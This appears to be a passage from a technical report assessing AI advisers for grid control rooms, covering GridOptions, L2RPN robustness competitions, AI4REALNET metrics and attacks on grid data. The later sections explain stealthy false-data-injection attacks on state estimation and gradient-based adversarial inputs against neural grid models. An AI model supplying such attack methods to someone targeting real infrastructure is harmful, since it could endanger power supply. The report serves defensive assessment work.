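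GridOptions gets its data from PowerFactory, where the plant's declared schedule was 0 MW. With that figure as input, the fast screening and the full calculation would have given matching but wrong results. Operators also told Koster that the forecasts ran only every one to three hours, so they were soon out of date.

A wrong grid model causes the same problem. If the model still includes a line that is out of service, as MISO's did in 2003, both calculations will show power flowing through it. NESO found that most vendors of such tools build a separate copy of the network model, which may not match the one in the EMS. TenneT reduces this risk by using its operational models, but these can also be wrong.

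The best remedy is to test the chosen strategy again in the EMS, on live measurements, shortly before switching. The operator in Koster's example tested his own two ideas this way. In 2024, Viebahn and colleagues suggested using the EMS's own solver to check strategies afterwards against real-time snapshots, because day-ahead data is "usually flawed". Those checks would show how often inaccurate forecasts had led the tool to suggest a bad strategy, but they would come too late to stop operators from using it.

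Other errors come from limits that the tool leaves out. While a coupler is open, the voltage phase angles on its two sides can diverge, and closing it across a large difference sends a sudden surge of power through the grid. The developers list voltage and phase-angle deviations as objectives for a later version, along with dynamic security, which includes whether generators stay synchronised after a disturbance. An AC power flow calculates voltages and angles, but the published description of the dashboard covers only loading and switching. An AC power flow cannot assess dynamic security because it describes a steady state.

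*Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids* (Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues, 2026) lists such omissions, collected by showing topologies to operators at European TSOs and asking, "would you switch this topology, and if not why?" The list includes safe voltage angles and magnitudes, few switching actions and coordination with neighbouring grids. Two of the paper's authors work at TenneT. NESO found no tool that handles thermal, voltage and stability limits together, automatically and at scale, so the problem is not specific to TenneT.

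The check may also miss the states between two topologies. If a strategy opens couplers at two substations and the second switch jams, the grid is left in a configuration that may never have been checked. NESO warns that the benefit of a set of switching actions does not show the effect of carrying out only some of them. The pipeline calculates the topology for each time step, but its published description does not cover the steps in between.

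### A fixed shortlist

In the first deployment, TenneT did not run the whole search every evening because it took too long, mainly due to the DC screening and the final AC calculation. Operators would also have faced unfamiliar strategies each day and would have had to understand each one before using it.

TenneT therefore gave operators a fixed shortlist. The search runs offline on many past days. Developers and operators review the results and update the list periodically, for example monthly. Each evening, only the AC calculation and the dashboard run, using the next day's forecast.

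This is a strong safeguard, although TenneT adopted it for speed and ease of use. A bad strategy from a faulty search can affect tomorrow's plan only if it passes the operators' review and then shows acceptable results in the AC calculation for that day. Engineers also have time to run studies on a short list that would be impractical to run on new strategies every evening. Bastianel, Ergun and Roald (2026), in *Grid Topology Optimization for Congestion Management Under High Renewable Penetrations*, make this argument for short-circuit and dynamic studies, which ordinary power-flow calculations do not cover. TenneT has not said publicly whether it does such studies for its shortlist.

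The shortlist can't respond to unusual days. If maintenance takes an important line out of service, or a large solar park connects a week after the last update, the best topology may not be on the list. If the model and the forecast include the change, the AC calculation should then show overloads for every strategy, so the operator at least knows that the list is no help.

Bastianel and colleagues tested short lists of topologies on a standard 118-bus test grid. For each of two pairs of substations, they calculated the best topology under 365 combinations of wind and demand and kept the four that came up most often. Choosing among these four reduced generation costs by up to 0.147% compared with leaving the topology unchanged, and the lists still saved money in tests on a full year of data. This suggests that a few topologies can be useful in many conditions, but each test involved only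 two substations, so the evidence is limited for an area with nine.

### Results and the operator study

Viebahn and colleagues (2024) report that fairly simple strategies often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10–20%. That would bring a line heading for 115% of its limit down to between 92% and about 104%, so switching alone may or may not be enough. On one example day, a strategy that switched two substations in the morning removed the overloads in all but one time step.

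They also found a significant improvement over the strategies that operators often consider, but gave no figures for it and left the analysis of a large set of congested days to a later article. They didn't report measured flows from days when operators had carried out a strategy. The 10–20% indicates how useful the tool can be, but an assessor can't use it to determine how often a recommendation would have been harmful.

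Viebahn and colleagues ran their 2025 operator study in the control room, with one operator at a time. All eight senior operators filled in a questionnaire on trust and worked through 11 small tasks. Nobody failed a task, and four operators needed no help. The average scores were 90 out of 100 for task success and 69 for trust.

In a second round, the researchers recorded three operators using the tool freely and asked them about usability and workload. Usability scored 92, and perceived workload scored 0, which is the best possible workload score. However, the researchers had picked two of the three operators because they had done very well in the first round, so the high usability score comes mostly from the people who found the tool easiest.

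These scores measure whether operators can use the tool and are willing to, not whether it is safe. An operator could score perfectly while choosing a strategy based on a wrong forecast. The researchers acknowledge that no test included a poor solution from the AI, and that a stressful situation might have produced different results. In the recordings, operators sometimes skipped the drawing that shows the exact switching actions because they already knew them, so they would have missed a mistake in the drawing.

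*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) argues that GridOptions reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance on AI because it presents evidence for and against several options instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. This is a plausible defence against automation bias, but the operator study did not test it. A suitable test would add a few defective strategies to the list, such as one whose calculation includes a line that is out of service, and count how many the operators reject.

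### When the tool is unavailable

Operators should be able to cope easily without GridOptions in its present role. The tool supports a study on the evening before, so they normally have hours to do the work another way. They can run their own switching ideas through PowerFactory or the EMS, keep the couplers closed if the grid allows it, or pay producers to change their output. Because the shortlist is fixed, they could also keep a copy outside the tool and test its strategies by hand. The search would be slower and the solution perhaps more expensive.

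A failure of PowerFactory would be worse, because it would stop both the check and one of the main manual alternatives. Operators could still use the EMS for their studies.

The data feed could also fail silently. Grid models and forecasts pass through several programs and a database before they reach the dashboard. The dashboard can only show the latest data that has arrived, although the developers write that it will always show the most up-to-date data. If the feed stopped, yesterday's results could still look normal. Operators choose the day and version of the data when they open the tool, which gives them one chance to notice that it is old.

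There appears to be no public test of how GridOptions responds to faults such as a stopped data feed, an old forecast or a wrong line status. There also appears to be no public security test, fallback procedure or outage drill. TenneT may have done all of this internally, and TSOs have good reasons to keep such results confidential, but outsiders cannot count unpublished tests as evidence.

### Uncertainty, wider scope and real time

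Since 2024, much of the research has dealt with the forecast problem. According to *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), a review of the field, methods that optimise for a single scenario probably fail to ensure security in grids with a lot of renewable generation. One alternative is to optimise over many possible forecasts at once, as *Day-Ahead Transmission Grid Topology Optimization Considering Renewable Energy Sources' Uncertainty* (2025) does. Another is to forecast the probability of congestion. In *Special Report for SC C2 Power System Operation and Control* (2026), de Oliveira, Jacobs and colleagues summarise a method that combines AI forecasts with fast AC calculations and misses far fewer congestion events than a single forecast at the same false-alarm rate.

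TenneT's own researchers have designed ways for operators to work with this uncertainty. At present, information flows only from GridOptions to the operator. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, propose an exchange that changes as the moment of action approaches:

- On the day before, the operator picks forecasts that differ, asks for strategies for each and has the tool test every strategy against the other forecasts.
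- During the day, the two build a plan in stages. The operator fixes one substation, asks for the best addition and repeats, and the tool raises an alert if conditions move outside the plan's limits.
- In real time, after an unexpected outage, the operator restricts the search to one region and to less than five minutes, then chooses a single plan.

These are designs and a prototype interface, not a system in service. Testing strategies against several forecasts would address the weakness that the 70 MW plant exposed, if one of the forecasts included a similar surprise. The real-time version would be harder to check. Operators would have minutes instead of an evening to question the result, and TenneT would have to speed up the AC calculation, one of the two slowest parts of GridOptions, or run it on fewer options.

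TenneT now has faster software for such calculations, a platform called ReFlow that it put into production in March 2026. *Grid Security at Scale* (2026), a case study by the open-source foundation LF Energy, reports that ReFlow runs many security analyses in parallel, at least ten times faster than the previous system. TenneT also wants to integrate topology optimisation into its security assessment and is developing a new operator interface, Nexus, though the case study does not mention GridOptions by name. ReFlow can use different calculation engines for different analyses, and TenneT intends to add engines for dynamic security and short circuits, which would cover some of the limits that GridOptions leaves out. A second engine could also recheck PowerFactory's results, but it would not have found the missing 70 MW if it had used the same forecast.

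## Robustness tests for learning agents in L2RPN and AI4REALNET

GridOptions takes about an hour to search for switching plans, which is too slow after an unexpected outage. A learning agent does the slow computation during training and can then propose an action almost at once. However, its neural network can have millions of parameters, and nobody can predict from them how the agent will behave in a new situation. Researchers therefore have such agents operate a simulated grid and record when the grid fails. Much of the public evidence comes from Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), a series of competitions that the French TSO, RTE, and its partners held between 2019 and 2023.

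### How an agent learns to run a grid

Reinforcement learning treats grid operation as a sequence of steps. At each step, the agent observes the state of the grid and takes an action, and the simulator returns the next state and a reward, a number that scores the result. An episode runs from a starting state until the time is up or the grid fails.

*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes what these terms meant in the 2020 competition. The state included the flow on every line, the generation and consumption at every node, and how long each disconnected line had been out. The agent could switch lines, rearrange substations or change generator output, with more than 70,000 switching actions available. Each step covered five minutes and an episode lasted a week, or 2,016 steps. The organisers fixed the competition score, but each team chose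 its own reward for training. The winning team used the simplest reward, which was how long the agent kept the grid running.

In the two-line example, with 60 MW on each 100 MW line, an agent that does nothing collects one point per step and ends the week with 2,016 points. An agent that cuts the transfer to 100 MW also ends with 2,016, so it gains nothing from the cut. If a line fails at step 500 and the agent has done nothing, the other line carries 120 MW and trips about 15 minutes later, which leaves the agent with around 503 points. The agent that cut the transfer still reaches 2,016. With such a reward, an agent can learn to respect the N-1 criterion only if lines fail during its training.

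The competitions run on Grid2Op, an open-source simulator that checks each action against the rules, calculates an AC power flow and produces the next state. The rules limit how often an agent can act on the same equipment and how many changes it can make at once. A line that stays overloaded for too long disconnects, which can overload other lines and start a cascade. The episode ends if any consumer loses supply. An agent can test an action on the current state before taking it, but it cannot foresee outages or the exact changes in supply and demand.

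Simulated operating experience is easy to generate. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) uses a Grid2Op test grid with 14 substations and 1,004 scenarios of 8,064 steps each. Each scenario covers 28 days, for a total of about 77 years of operation.

### An opponent that disconnects lines

In 2020 the organisers added a robustness track, in which an opponent disconnects lines while the agent runs the grid. The grid was about a third of a standard 118-bus test network. *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (Omnes, Marot and Donnot, 2020) describes the opponent's attacks. Once in every 24 hours, at a random time, the opponent disconnects one of ten lines for four hours. It picks each line with a probability proportional to the line's current loading divided by its average loading. A line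 at 80% of its rating that averages 40% is therefore twice as likely to be picked as a line at 60% that averages 60%. The ten lines also went out for maintenance, so agents had already encountered these outages in training.

The organisers scored each agent on 24 separate weeks, two from each month of the year. For each week, an agent scored −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for lasting only as long as an agent that does nothing, and 80 for reaching the end, with up to 20 more points for lower operating costs. The final score was the average over all the weeks. An agent that completed 18 weeks and did no better than inaction in the other six would score at least 60.

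Baidu's agent won with a score of 59.26, ahead of Huawei's with 46.89 and one from State Grid of China with 44.62. In nine of the 24 weeks, none of the three agents reached the end. Marot and colleagues later judged that four of those weeks were difficult but solvable by switching alone, three also needed changes in generation, and two were nearly impossible with the actions available.

Baidu's winning agent performed unevenly in one December week. At six in the morning, the opponent disconnected a very high voltage line that supplied much of one region. Over the next four hours, Baidu's agent took 20 actions, some in combined sequences of three to five, and was the only agent to keep the grid running. Marot and colleagues call some of these sequences superhuman because people find it hard to study combinations of more than three actions. The agent then failed after another attack that they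 think a human could most probably have handled.

In an advisory-only design, an operator with a few minutes to judge a five-step plan may not be able to see why it works, and the agent's success on harder problems does not guarantee that its recommendation on a simpler one is sound.

### Does training against the opponent help?

Omnes and colleagues ran several agents in the robustness competition and in an earlier 2020 competition that had no opponent. The last column below shows each agent's drop in score as a share of its score without the opponent.

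| Agent | Trained with opponent | Score without opponent | Score with opponent | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu, robustness track | Yes | 71.21 | 61.05 | 14% |
| Huawei | Yes | 63.97 | 52.42 | 18% |
| State Grid of China | Yes | 73.73 | 45.00 | 39% |
| Baidu, earlier competition | No | 58.21 | 19.10 | 67% |
| Simple baseline | No | 25.75 | 10.76 | 58% |

The agent with the highest score in calm conditions lost far more than the other two agents trained with the opponent, so a ranking without disturbances is a poor guide to robustness. The table also suggests that training against line losses helps, but it includes only one strong agent trained without them, which Omnes and colleagues say is too little evidence to settle the matter. Baidu's two agents also differed in other ways.

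They also measured how well each agent had prepared the grid before any line was lost. At each step they simulated the loss of each of the ten lines and gave it a score *S* of 1 if no overload followed and 0 otherwise. They then ordered the ten results from worst to best and added them up with falling weights:

*R* = Σ *w*ⱼ*S*ⱼ, where *w*ⱼ = exp(−*λ*(*j* − 1)/(*n* − 1))

Here *n* is the number of lines, and *λ* is set so that the worst 20% of line losses carry 95% of the weight. If one in ten single-line losses would cause an overload, the agent scores 90% under a plain average, 0 under a strict worst-case score, and about 22% of the maximum under this formula. An assessor who sees only the 90% could easily miss that the grid violates the N-1 criterion.

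By this measure, Baidu's agent was clearly the best prepared. Huawei's agent was hardly better than the simple baseline, although its competition score was almost five times the baseline's. That score probably came from reacting well after a line loss, which the measure leaves out. A control room needs both preparation and good reactions, because a grid that is secure only if somebody reacts within 15 minutes depends on both that person and the software being available.

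### How the winners combined learning, simulation and rules

All of the top ten teams used Grid2Op's simulation function to test candidate actions before choosing one, rather than relying on a neural network alone. They also cut the 70,000 possible actions to 1,000 or fewer and added fixed rules, such as reconnecting a line as soon as the simulator allowed it.

Huawei's scores during development give a rough idea of what learning contributed. The team's initial expert system, which simulated 200 selected actions, scored 40 to 45. A neural network trained to imitate it scored about 40, and reinforcement learning raised that to nearly 50. Baidu gained about 10 points late in the competition by switching to an evolutionary method, which makes random changes to the network's parameters and keeps those that work. A team without a learning agent came fifth by simulating a short list of actions.

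Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) conclude in *Learning to Run Power Networks* that pure reinforcement learning is not sufficient for the task. Their agent combines a neural network with a tree search that simulates sequences of actions several steps ahead.

In these hybrids, the simulation works much like the separate power-flow check in GridOptions and provides some of the robustness that the competition measured. If a vendor removes the simulation to make the tool faster, the competition scores no longer apply to the tool.

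Many agents do nothing until a line comes close to its limit, which conflicts with normal operating practice. The baseline version of Zetto and colleagues' agent, for example, waits until a line reaches 98% of its limit. In the two-line example, such an agent would leave the transfer alone and try to fix the overload after a line had failed. It might survive the episode, but the grid would violate the N-1 criterion the whole time.

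### A limited budget of alarms

An agent that sometimes fails is easier to work with if it warns the operator in time. The 2021 competition tested this ability on the same part of the 118-bus network. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the competition's rules and results. An agent could raise an alarm and name one of three regions where it expected trouble. To prevent constant alarms, the organisers gave the agent an attention budget of at most 3 units. Each alarm uses 1 unit, and the budget recovers by 1.5 units a day.

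If the grid survives the week, the alarm score is 100. If it fails, an alarm counts only if the agent raised it between 10 and 60 minutes earlier, and the best time is 35 minutes before the failure. For an alarm *d* minutes ahead, the score is

*S* = 100 × *F* × [1 − ((*d* − 35)/25)²]

where *F* is 1 for the right region and about 0.67 for a wrong one. (The formula printed in the paper has no square, but the scores in its results fit only with one.) A failure without a valid alarm scores −200. The alarm score makes up 30% of the total and operating performance the other 70%.

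If the grid fails in the north at 15:00, an alarm at 14:25 that names the north scores 100. At 14:40 the alarm would score 64, or about 43 if it named the wrong region. An alarm at 14:52 leaves the operator too little time to study the problem, so the agent scores −200. A false alarm carries no direct penalty. But an agent that starts with a full alarm budget and raises three false alarms around 09:00 needs 16 hours to recover one unit, so it cannot raise an alarm at 14:25 and also scores −200.

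The two best agents each kept the grid running in 16 of the 24 weeks. The winner gave a valid alarm before five of its eight failures, and the runner-up before four of its eight. The individual scores imply that eight of these nine alarms named the wrong region. In the seven failures without a valid alarm, the alarm usually came only 10 minutes ahead, often because the grid collapsed soon after losing an important line.

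Some of the good timing was also luck. In at least two cases, an agent's last alarm was well timed partly because the agent had no budget left for another. The winner raised about 0.63 alarms a day, which is probably manageable for an operator. The score gives little information on how many of these were false, because false alarms are not penalised in a week that the grid survives.

Marot and colleagues also tried a simple rule that raises an alarm when one line is out and another is overloaded. The rule gave a successful alarm in 14 of 24 month-long scenarios with an agent that took no action, and in 10 with a more capable agent. When they also simulated further line losses, the numbers rose to 21 and 13. The capable agent's failures were harder to predict because it solved easy problems itself and failed only in complicated situations. This is a problem for any control room that plans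 to rely on warnings, because operators may get less notice when a better agent fails, even if it fails less often.

### AI4REALNET's requirements and measures

AI4REALNET is an EU-funded project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic, and its partners include RTE and TenneT. Its grid use case is an assistant that recommends actions for congestion in real time. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, specify the time limit for such advice as the last time to decide:

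last time to decide = deadline − lead time of the action

If an overloaded line will trip at 15:20 and a power station needs 12 minutes to reduce its output, the operator has to decide by 15:08. A correct recommendation that arrives at 15:10 fails this requirement. The formula also gives testers a clear way to score late answers, which an average computing time does not.

The project's test plan has 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios across the three sectors, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's service for research results. Perturbation agents, which extend the idea of the L2RPN opponent, simulate cyberattacks as well as equipment failures. The plan also covers workload, trust and usability, so it tests the operator and the software together. *AI4REALNET's Evaluation and test protocols* organises this work into two validation campaigns in realistic digital environments,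 so the evidence will still come largely from simulation.

Robustness, reliability and resilience need separate measures. The relative drop in the table above is a simple measure of robustness:

(*score without disturbance* − *score with disturbance*) / *score without disturbance*

Reliability is how often the agent completes its task. For example, an agent that completes 16 of 24 weeks has a reliability of 67%. Resilience is how well performance recovers after a disturbance. It can be measured by adding up the performance lost at each step until the agent is back to normal. An agent that loses 20% for one hour (12 steps) has a total loss of 240 percentage-point steps, while one that loses 5% for ten hours (120 steps) has a total loss of 600. The second agent loses more overall because it recovers more slowly, even though it looks more robust at any given moment.

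The project's approach extends beyond testing before deployment. The framework by Leyli-abadi and colleagues requires continuous monitoring of the AI in service for properties such as robustness and generalisation, and a regulatory check of the final decision against trustworthiness indicators. *Building smarter grids with AI* (Bessa, 2025) lists predicting agent failures as one of the project's goals. The project's software platform, AINETUS, includes an alarm function alongside its learning agents, according to slides by AI4REALNET (2026). The platform uses Grid2Op for training and benchmarking, as LF Energy explains, so it has many of the simulator's strengths and limits.

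### Perturbed observations and changed grids

The L2RPN opponent changes the grid and lets the agent see the change. An agent can also fail when the grid is fine but its readings are wrong, and this needs a different test. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) tests an agent that controls voltages by altering its observations slightly at each step. It compares two ways of choosing the alteration. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) makes one change in the direction that harms the agent most:

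*x*′ = *x* + *δ* × sign(∇*L*)

where *x* is the observation, *δ* is the size of the change and ∇*L* shows how the agent's loss, a measure of its error, responds to each input. Projected gradient descent (PGD) makes several smaller changes and recalculates the direction after each one.

Over 50 test episodes of 24 steps each, PGD reduced the agent's Q-value, its estimate of the reward to come, by nearly twice as much as FGSM, with alterations less than half as large. The size of an error is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous it is. A tester who adds random noise to the meters, or uses only the simpler attack, can get a reassuring result from an agent that is easy to mislead. For an operator, a count of voltage limit violations would be more informative than a fall in the Q-value, because the agent's own estimate can be wrong.

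Reducing the number of measurements an agent observes gives faulty or manipulated data fewer ways into its neural network. Zetto and colleagues found that an agent that observed only line loads survived 7,340 of 8,064 steps at its best, compared with 7,287 for one with all the available data. The difference is less than 1%, but the smaller set also made training faster and steadier. However, the tree search still needs a full model of the grid to simulate actions, so errors in other measurements can mislead the agent.

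*Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025) trained each type of agent five times with an opponent that disconnects lines and five times without. Training with the opponent gave lower rewards but much less variation between runs, which the paper takes as a sign of more robust policies. Low variation shows that training gives repeatable results, but those results can still be mediocre. The survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports less encouraging results from its own experiments on the 14-substation grid, where agents struggled when an opponent attacked.

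The best L2RPN evidence on a changing grid comes from the other track of the 2020 competition. Agents trained on energy mixes with 10% to 30% renewables and then faced mixes they had not seen. Every week with 17% or 22% renewables was completed by at least one agent. The seven weeks that no agent completed all had 27% or 32%. Three of those were impossible from the start because the grid was already badly overloaded, so the result exaggerates the agents' weakness. Still, the agents did worse with more renewables, and a TSO that adds solar parks every year is moving its grid in that direction.

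### From the simulator to a control room

The simulator gives agents two advantages they would lack in a control room. They receive the complete state of the grid at every step, while a real EMS has missing readings and sometimes a wrong line status. They also test their actions on the same model that determines the outcome. An agent at MISO in 2003 would have tested its actions on a model with the wrong lines in service. An L2RPN score provides no evidence about this kind of failure. A TSO could test for it by replaying archived EMS data, with the bad readings left in, and checking what the agent would have recommended.

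The competition grids are also much smaller than many real transmission networks, with at most 118 buses compared with potentially thousands. Mussi and colleagues say reinforcement learning struggles in large networks. But a TSO might use an agent for only one congested region, as TenneT does with GridOptions, and the competition results are more relevant to that case.

The opponent is also milder than some real events. In 2020 it removed one line a day. In 2021 it varied the timing and kept each line out for two to eight hours, but it still attacked only one line at a time. FirstEnergy lost three lines in 36 minutes, and the first was so lightly loaded that an opponent that favoured heavily loaded lines might rarely have picked it.

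Random attacks can easily miss a specific weakness. Suppose an agent fails only if one particular line trips between seven and eight in the morning. An opponent that picks one of ten lines and one of 24 hours at random each day would hit that combination on average once in 240 days, so a 24-week test has about a 50% chance of never trying it. An attacker who knows about the weakness needs only one attempt. A TSO therefore needs random tests to estimate how often ordinary faults cause trouble, and a search for the worst case to find out how bad the outcome can get.

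Average scores also hide failures. The best version of Zetto and colleagues' agent survived 98.43% of the steps on the 14-substation grid, or 7,937 out of 8,064 on average, with a standard deviation of 515. That mean and standard deviation would fit an agent that fails in about 6% of the four-week episodes, roughly eight days before the end, or about once every 16 months. This is only one possible pattern, but it shows why surviving 98% of steps does not make an agent 98% safe. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) also reports average reward and steps survived, though it usefully adds the full decision time per step. For assurance, researchers should also publish the number of failed episodes and how much demand went unsupplied in each.

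Finally, the agents act alone in these tests, whereas an operator decides whether to follow an advisory tool. The tool could be safer in service than in the tests because the operator can refuse a bad action, but it could also be less safe if the operator carries out only part of a plan, as can happen with GridOptions.

### What a test without failures proves

An agent that passes every trial may still fail in later ones, and the rule of three gives an approximate upper bound on its failure rate. If an agent fails in each trial with probability *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*. After 3,000 trials without a failure, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

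A perfect result in the 24 weeks of an L2RPN competition would have been much weaker evidence, because it would still have been consistent with a failure rate of up to about 12%, or one week in eight. Even a failure rate of 0.1% may be too high for a tool that operators use often. If they consult it 20 times a day, it would fail about once every 50 days.

The trials have to be independent. The 2,016 steps of one simulated week share the same weather and demand, so they are closer to one trial than to 2,016. Running the same 24 weeks again with the same line losses adds almost no information. A simulator, unlike a control room trial, can produce 3,000 different weeks, or about 58 years of operation.

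The bound also covers only the conditions the tester sampled. Suppose one real decision in 100 involves something the simulator never produces, such as a wrong line status. The agent could fail in all of those cases and still pass all 3,000 trials, so its true failure rate could be about 1.1%, eleven times the bound. More trials of the same kind would not reveal the problem. The tester would have to add wrong line statuses to the simulation and count those failures separately. The rule gives no bound for deliberate attacks, because an attacker does not choose conditions at random.

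## False measurements and the data an AI tool relies on

An attacker can mislead an AI adviser without tampering with the adviser itself, by altering the measurements it relies on. Engineers call this false data injection. The adviser uses the state estimator's estimate of the grid's state, which is based on readings that arrive over communication links from many substations. In the two-line example, three altered readings hid a violation of the N-1 criterion because they were consistent with one another.

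### How the state estimator finds a bad reading

In its linear form, the measurement model behind state estimation is

*z* = *Hx* + *e*

*z* is the list of meter readings, and *x* is the list of state variables, the unknown quantities that determine all the flows. In the DC approximation, these are the voltage angles at the substations. The matrix *H*, which is calculated from the grid's topology and line reactances, gives the reading each meter should show for any state. The measurement error is *e*.

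If all the meters are equally accurate, the state that fits the readings best is

*x̂* = (*H*ᵀ*H*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*z*

The program then calculates what the meters should have read in that state, *Hx̂*, and compares this with the actual readings, *z*. The length of the difference, ‖*z* − *Hx̂*‖, is the residual. If it exceeds a threshold, at least one reading is probably bad. Engineers set the threshold based on the meters' normal error. A lower threshold catches smaller faults but raises more false alarms.

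Suppose three lines, each with a reactance of 1, connect three substations in a triangle. The third substation is the reference, with an angle of zero, and the other two have angles *x*₁ and *x*₂. The flows on the three lines are then *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₁ − *x*₂. Each line has a meter, and the true readings are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, as fractions of a base value.

| Readings | Best fit | Residual |
|---|---|---|
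| True: 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 | 0 |
| Third reading changed: 0.3, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.333, 0.067, 0.267 | 0.058 |
| First and third changed: 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 | 0 |

When only the third reading changes, the readings are inconsistent, since 0.3 − 0.1 is not 0.3. The best fit spreads the mismatch of 0.1 evenly over the three meters, about 0.033 on each, which gives a residual of √(3 × 0.033²), or about 0.058. When the first reading changes as well, the readings are consistent. The estimator then reports an angle of 0.4 at the first substation, and the data contain no sign of an error. An attacker could also change the readings in the opposite direction to make a line that carries 0.4 appear to carry 0.3.

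### Changes that leave the residual alone

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False data injection attacks against state estimation in electric power grids*, showed that this works in general. Suppose an attacker adds a list of changes *a* to the readings, and *a* = *Hc* for some list of numbers *c*. The estimator's answer then moves from *x̂* to *x̂* + *c*, and the new residual is

‖*z* + *Hc* − *H*(*x̂* + *c*)‖ = ‖*z* − *Hx̂*‖

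which is the same as before. In the triangle, *c* is (0.1, 0) and *Hc* is (0.1, 0, 0.1). The result holds for a *c* of any size, so the residual test places no limit on how wrong the estimate can be. More elaborate methods for finding bad readings do not help if they start from the same residual.

In a longer journal version under the same title, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) calculated how many meters an attacker needs to control. With *m* meters and *n* state variables, any *m* − *n* + 1 meters are enough. In the triangle, that means any two of the three. A well-chosen set can be far smaller on a real grid, because most substations connect to only a few others and so affect only a few meters. On five standard test grids with 9 to 300 buses, altering four meters was enough to put an undetected error into the estimate. On the largest grid, which had 1,122 meters, putting a chosen error into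 a chosen state variable required altering about 10 meters in most cases.

An attacker who cannot choose which meters to compromise has a harder task. When the attacker controlled a random 30% of the meters, Liu and colleagues found a workable attack in about 60% of trials on the 300-bus grid and 10% on a 118-bus grid.

### What the attacker must know and reach

The attacker needs to know *H*, or at least the part of it around the target. *H* changes whenever a line trips or is taken out for maintenance, and the current version normally exists only in the control centre. The attacker also has to alter several readings at once, either at the meters, which are mostly inside protected substations, or on the way to the state estimator. Liu and colleagues acknowledge both difficulties and add that experienced operators may notice something odd.

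Their calculations also use the DC approximation, whereas a real grid follows the non-linear AC equations, so an attack built on the approximation may leave a residual. This makes the attack harder but not impossible. An attacker who also knows the present state of the grid can calculate false readings from the AC equations, and these pass the test for the same reason.

Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) examined in *N-1 Reliability Makes It Difficult for False Data Injection Attacks* whether such an attack would do physical harm. In their simulations, false readings make some demand appear to move from one place to another. The dispatch program, which sets generator output, responds to this apparent shift, and the new generation pattern can overload a real line. Earlier studies had found such overloads, but they used a simplified dispatch program that ignored the N-1 criterion.

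Chu and colleagues used an artificial 2,000-bus grid modelled on Texas and gave the attacker complete knowledge of the control centre's software. With all equipment in service, attacks on the five most heavily loaded branches did not overload any of them, even when the attacker could misstate demand by up to 90%. They then targeted 25 branches that would come close to their limits if a particular other branch were lost. The attacks pushed eight of them over the limit, mostly by less than 10%, and only if that loss occurred. One attack required control of the measurements in an area of more than 800 buses. The attacker would also have to cause the outage or wait for it, and anyone able to disconnect lines at will has simpler ways to cause a blackout.

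This is good evidence that false data alone rarely causes a blackout on a grid with spare capacity, but it is less reassuring about the N-1 criterion. In one of the simulated attacks, the operator's contingency analysis showed no violation, when losing one line would actually have loaded another to 112% of its limit. FirstEnergy's grid was in a comparable condition in 2003 after its first 345 kilovolt line tripped. At peak demand, the most heavily loaded branch of the simulated grid carried only about 77% of its rating. A TSO that uses an AI tool to run its lines closer to their limits gives up some of the protection that this spare capacity provides.

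### Small changes that mislead a learned model

A learned model can give a wrong answer even when the state estimate is nearly right. Many are classifiers that label a grid state as secure or insecure, and a small change in the inputs can flip the label.

Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 100 readings by a weight of either 0.05 or −0.05, adds the results and reports "secure" if the total is above zero. The total is currently −0.04, so the classifier labels the grid insecure. If an attacker shifts every reading by 0.01, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, the total rises by 100 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.05, to 0.01, and the label changes to "secure". Random errors of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by only about 0.005. Gradient attacks exploit the same effect in neural networks.

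*AI-Enhanced Resilience in Power Systems* (2025) and *QSTAformer* (2025) study attacks of this kind on neural networks that predict whether voltages will remain stable in the seconds after a disturbance. The attacks include the two gradient attacks that researchers have tried on a voltage-control agent and the Carlini and Wagner attack, which searches for a misleading input by solving an optimisation problem. The Carlini and Wagner attack succeeds more often but needs more computing. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's structure, parameters and training data. Few outsiders would know this much about a control-room tool, but the TSO and its supplier do, so they can use white-box attacks to find the worst case before deployment.

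In a more detailed experiment, Parker (2026, *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model*) trained a network with about 7.5 million parameters to replace the power-flow calculation, using 48,600 solved cases from a 14-bus grid. Starting from ten of those cases, he searched for the smallest input change that would make the network predict an acceptable voltage, at least 94% of the normal value, at a bus where the AC equations gave 90% or less. The search succeeded in 64 of 90 attempts, usually by changing only one or two inputs. In one case, changing the voltage at a single bus by 4% of its normal value was enough.

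Parker was looking for failures, so the 64 successful searches do not give an error rate for ordinary operation. The solver may have missed failures in the 26 unsuccessful searches, which therefore do not prove that the network was safe in those cases. Worse cases may also exist, because Parker kept demand fixed.

These inputs were within the grid's permitted range, so a grid could reach such a state without an attacker. Many of them had voltages near the lower limit, and Parker suggests adding more low-voltage examples to the training data. A separate AC power-flow check, like the one in GridOptions, would catch all of these errors, but a TSO that replaced the check with a fast neural network would lose this protection.

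### Attacks on the detectors

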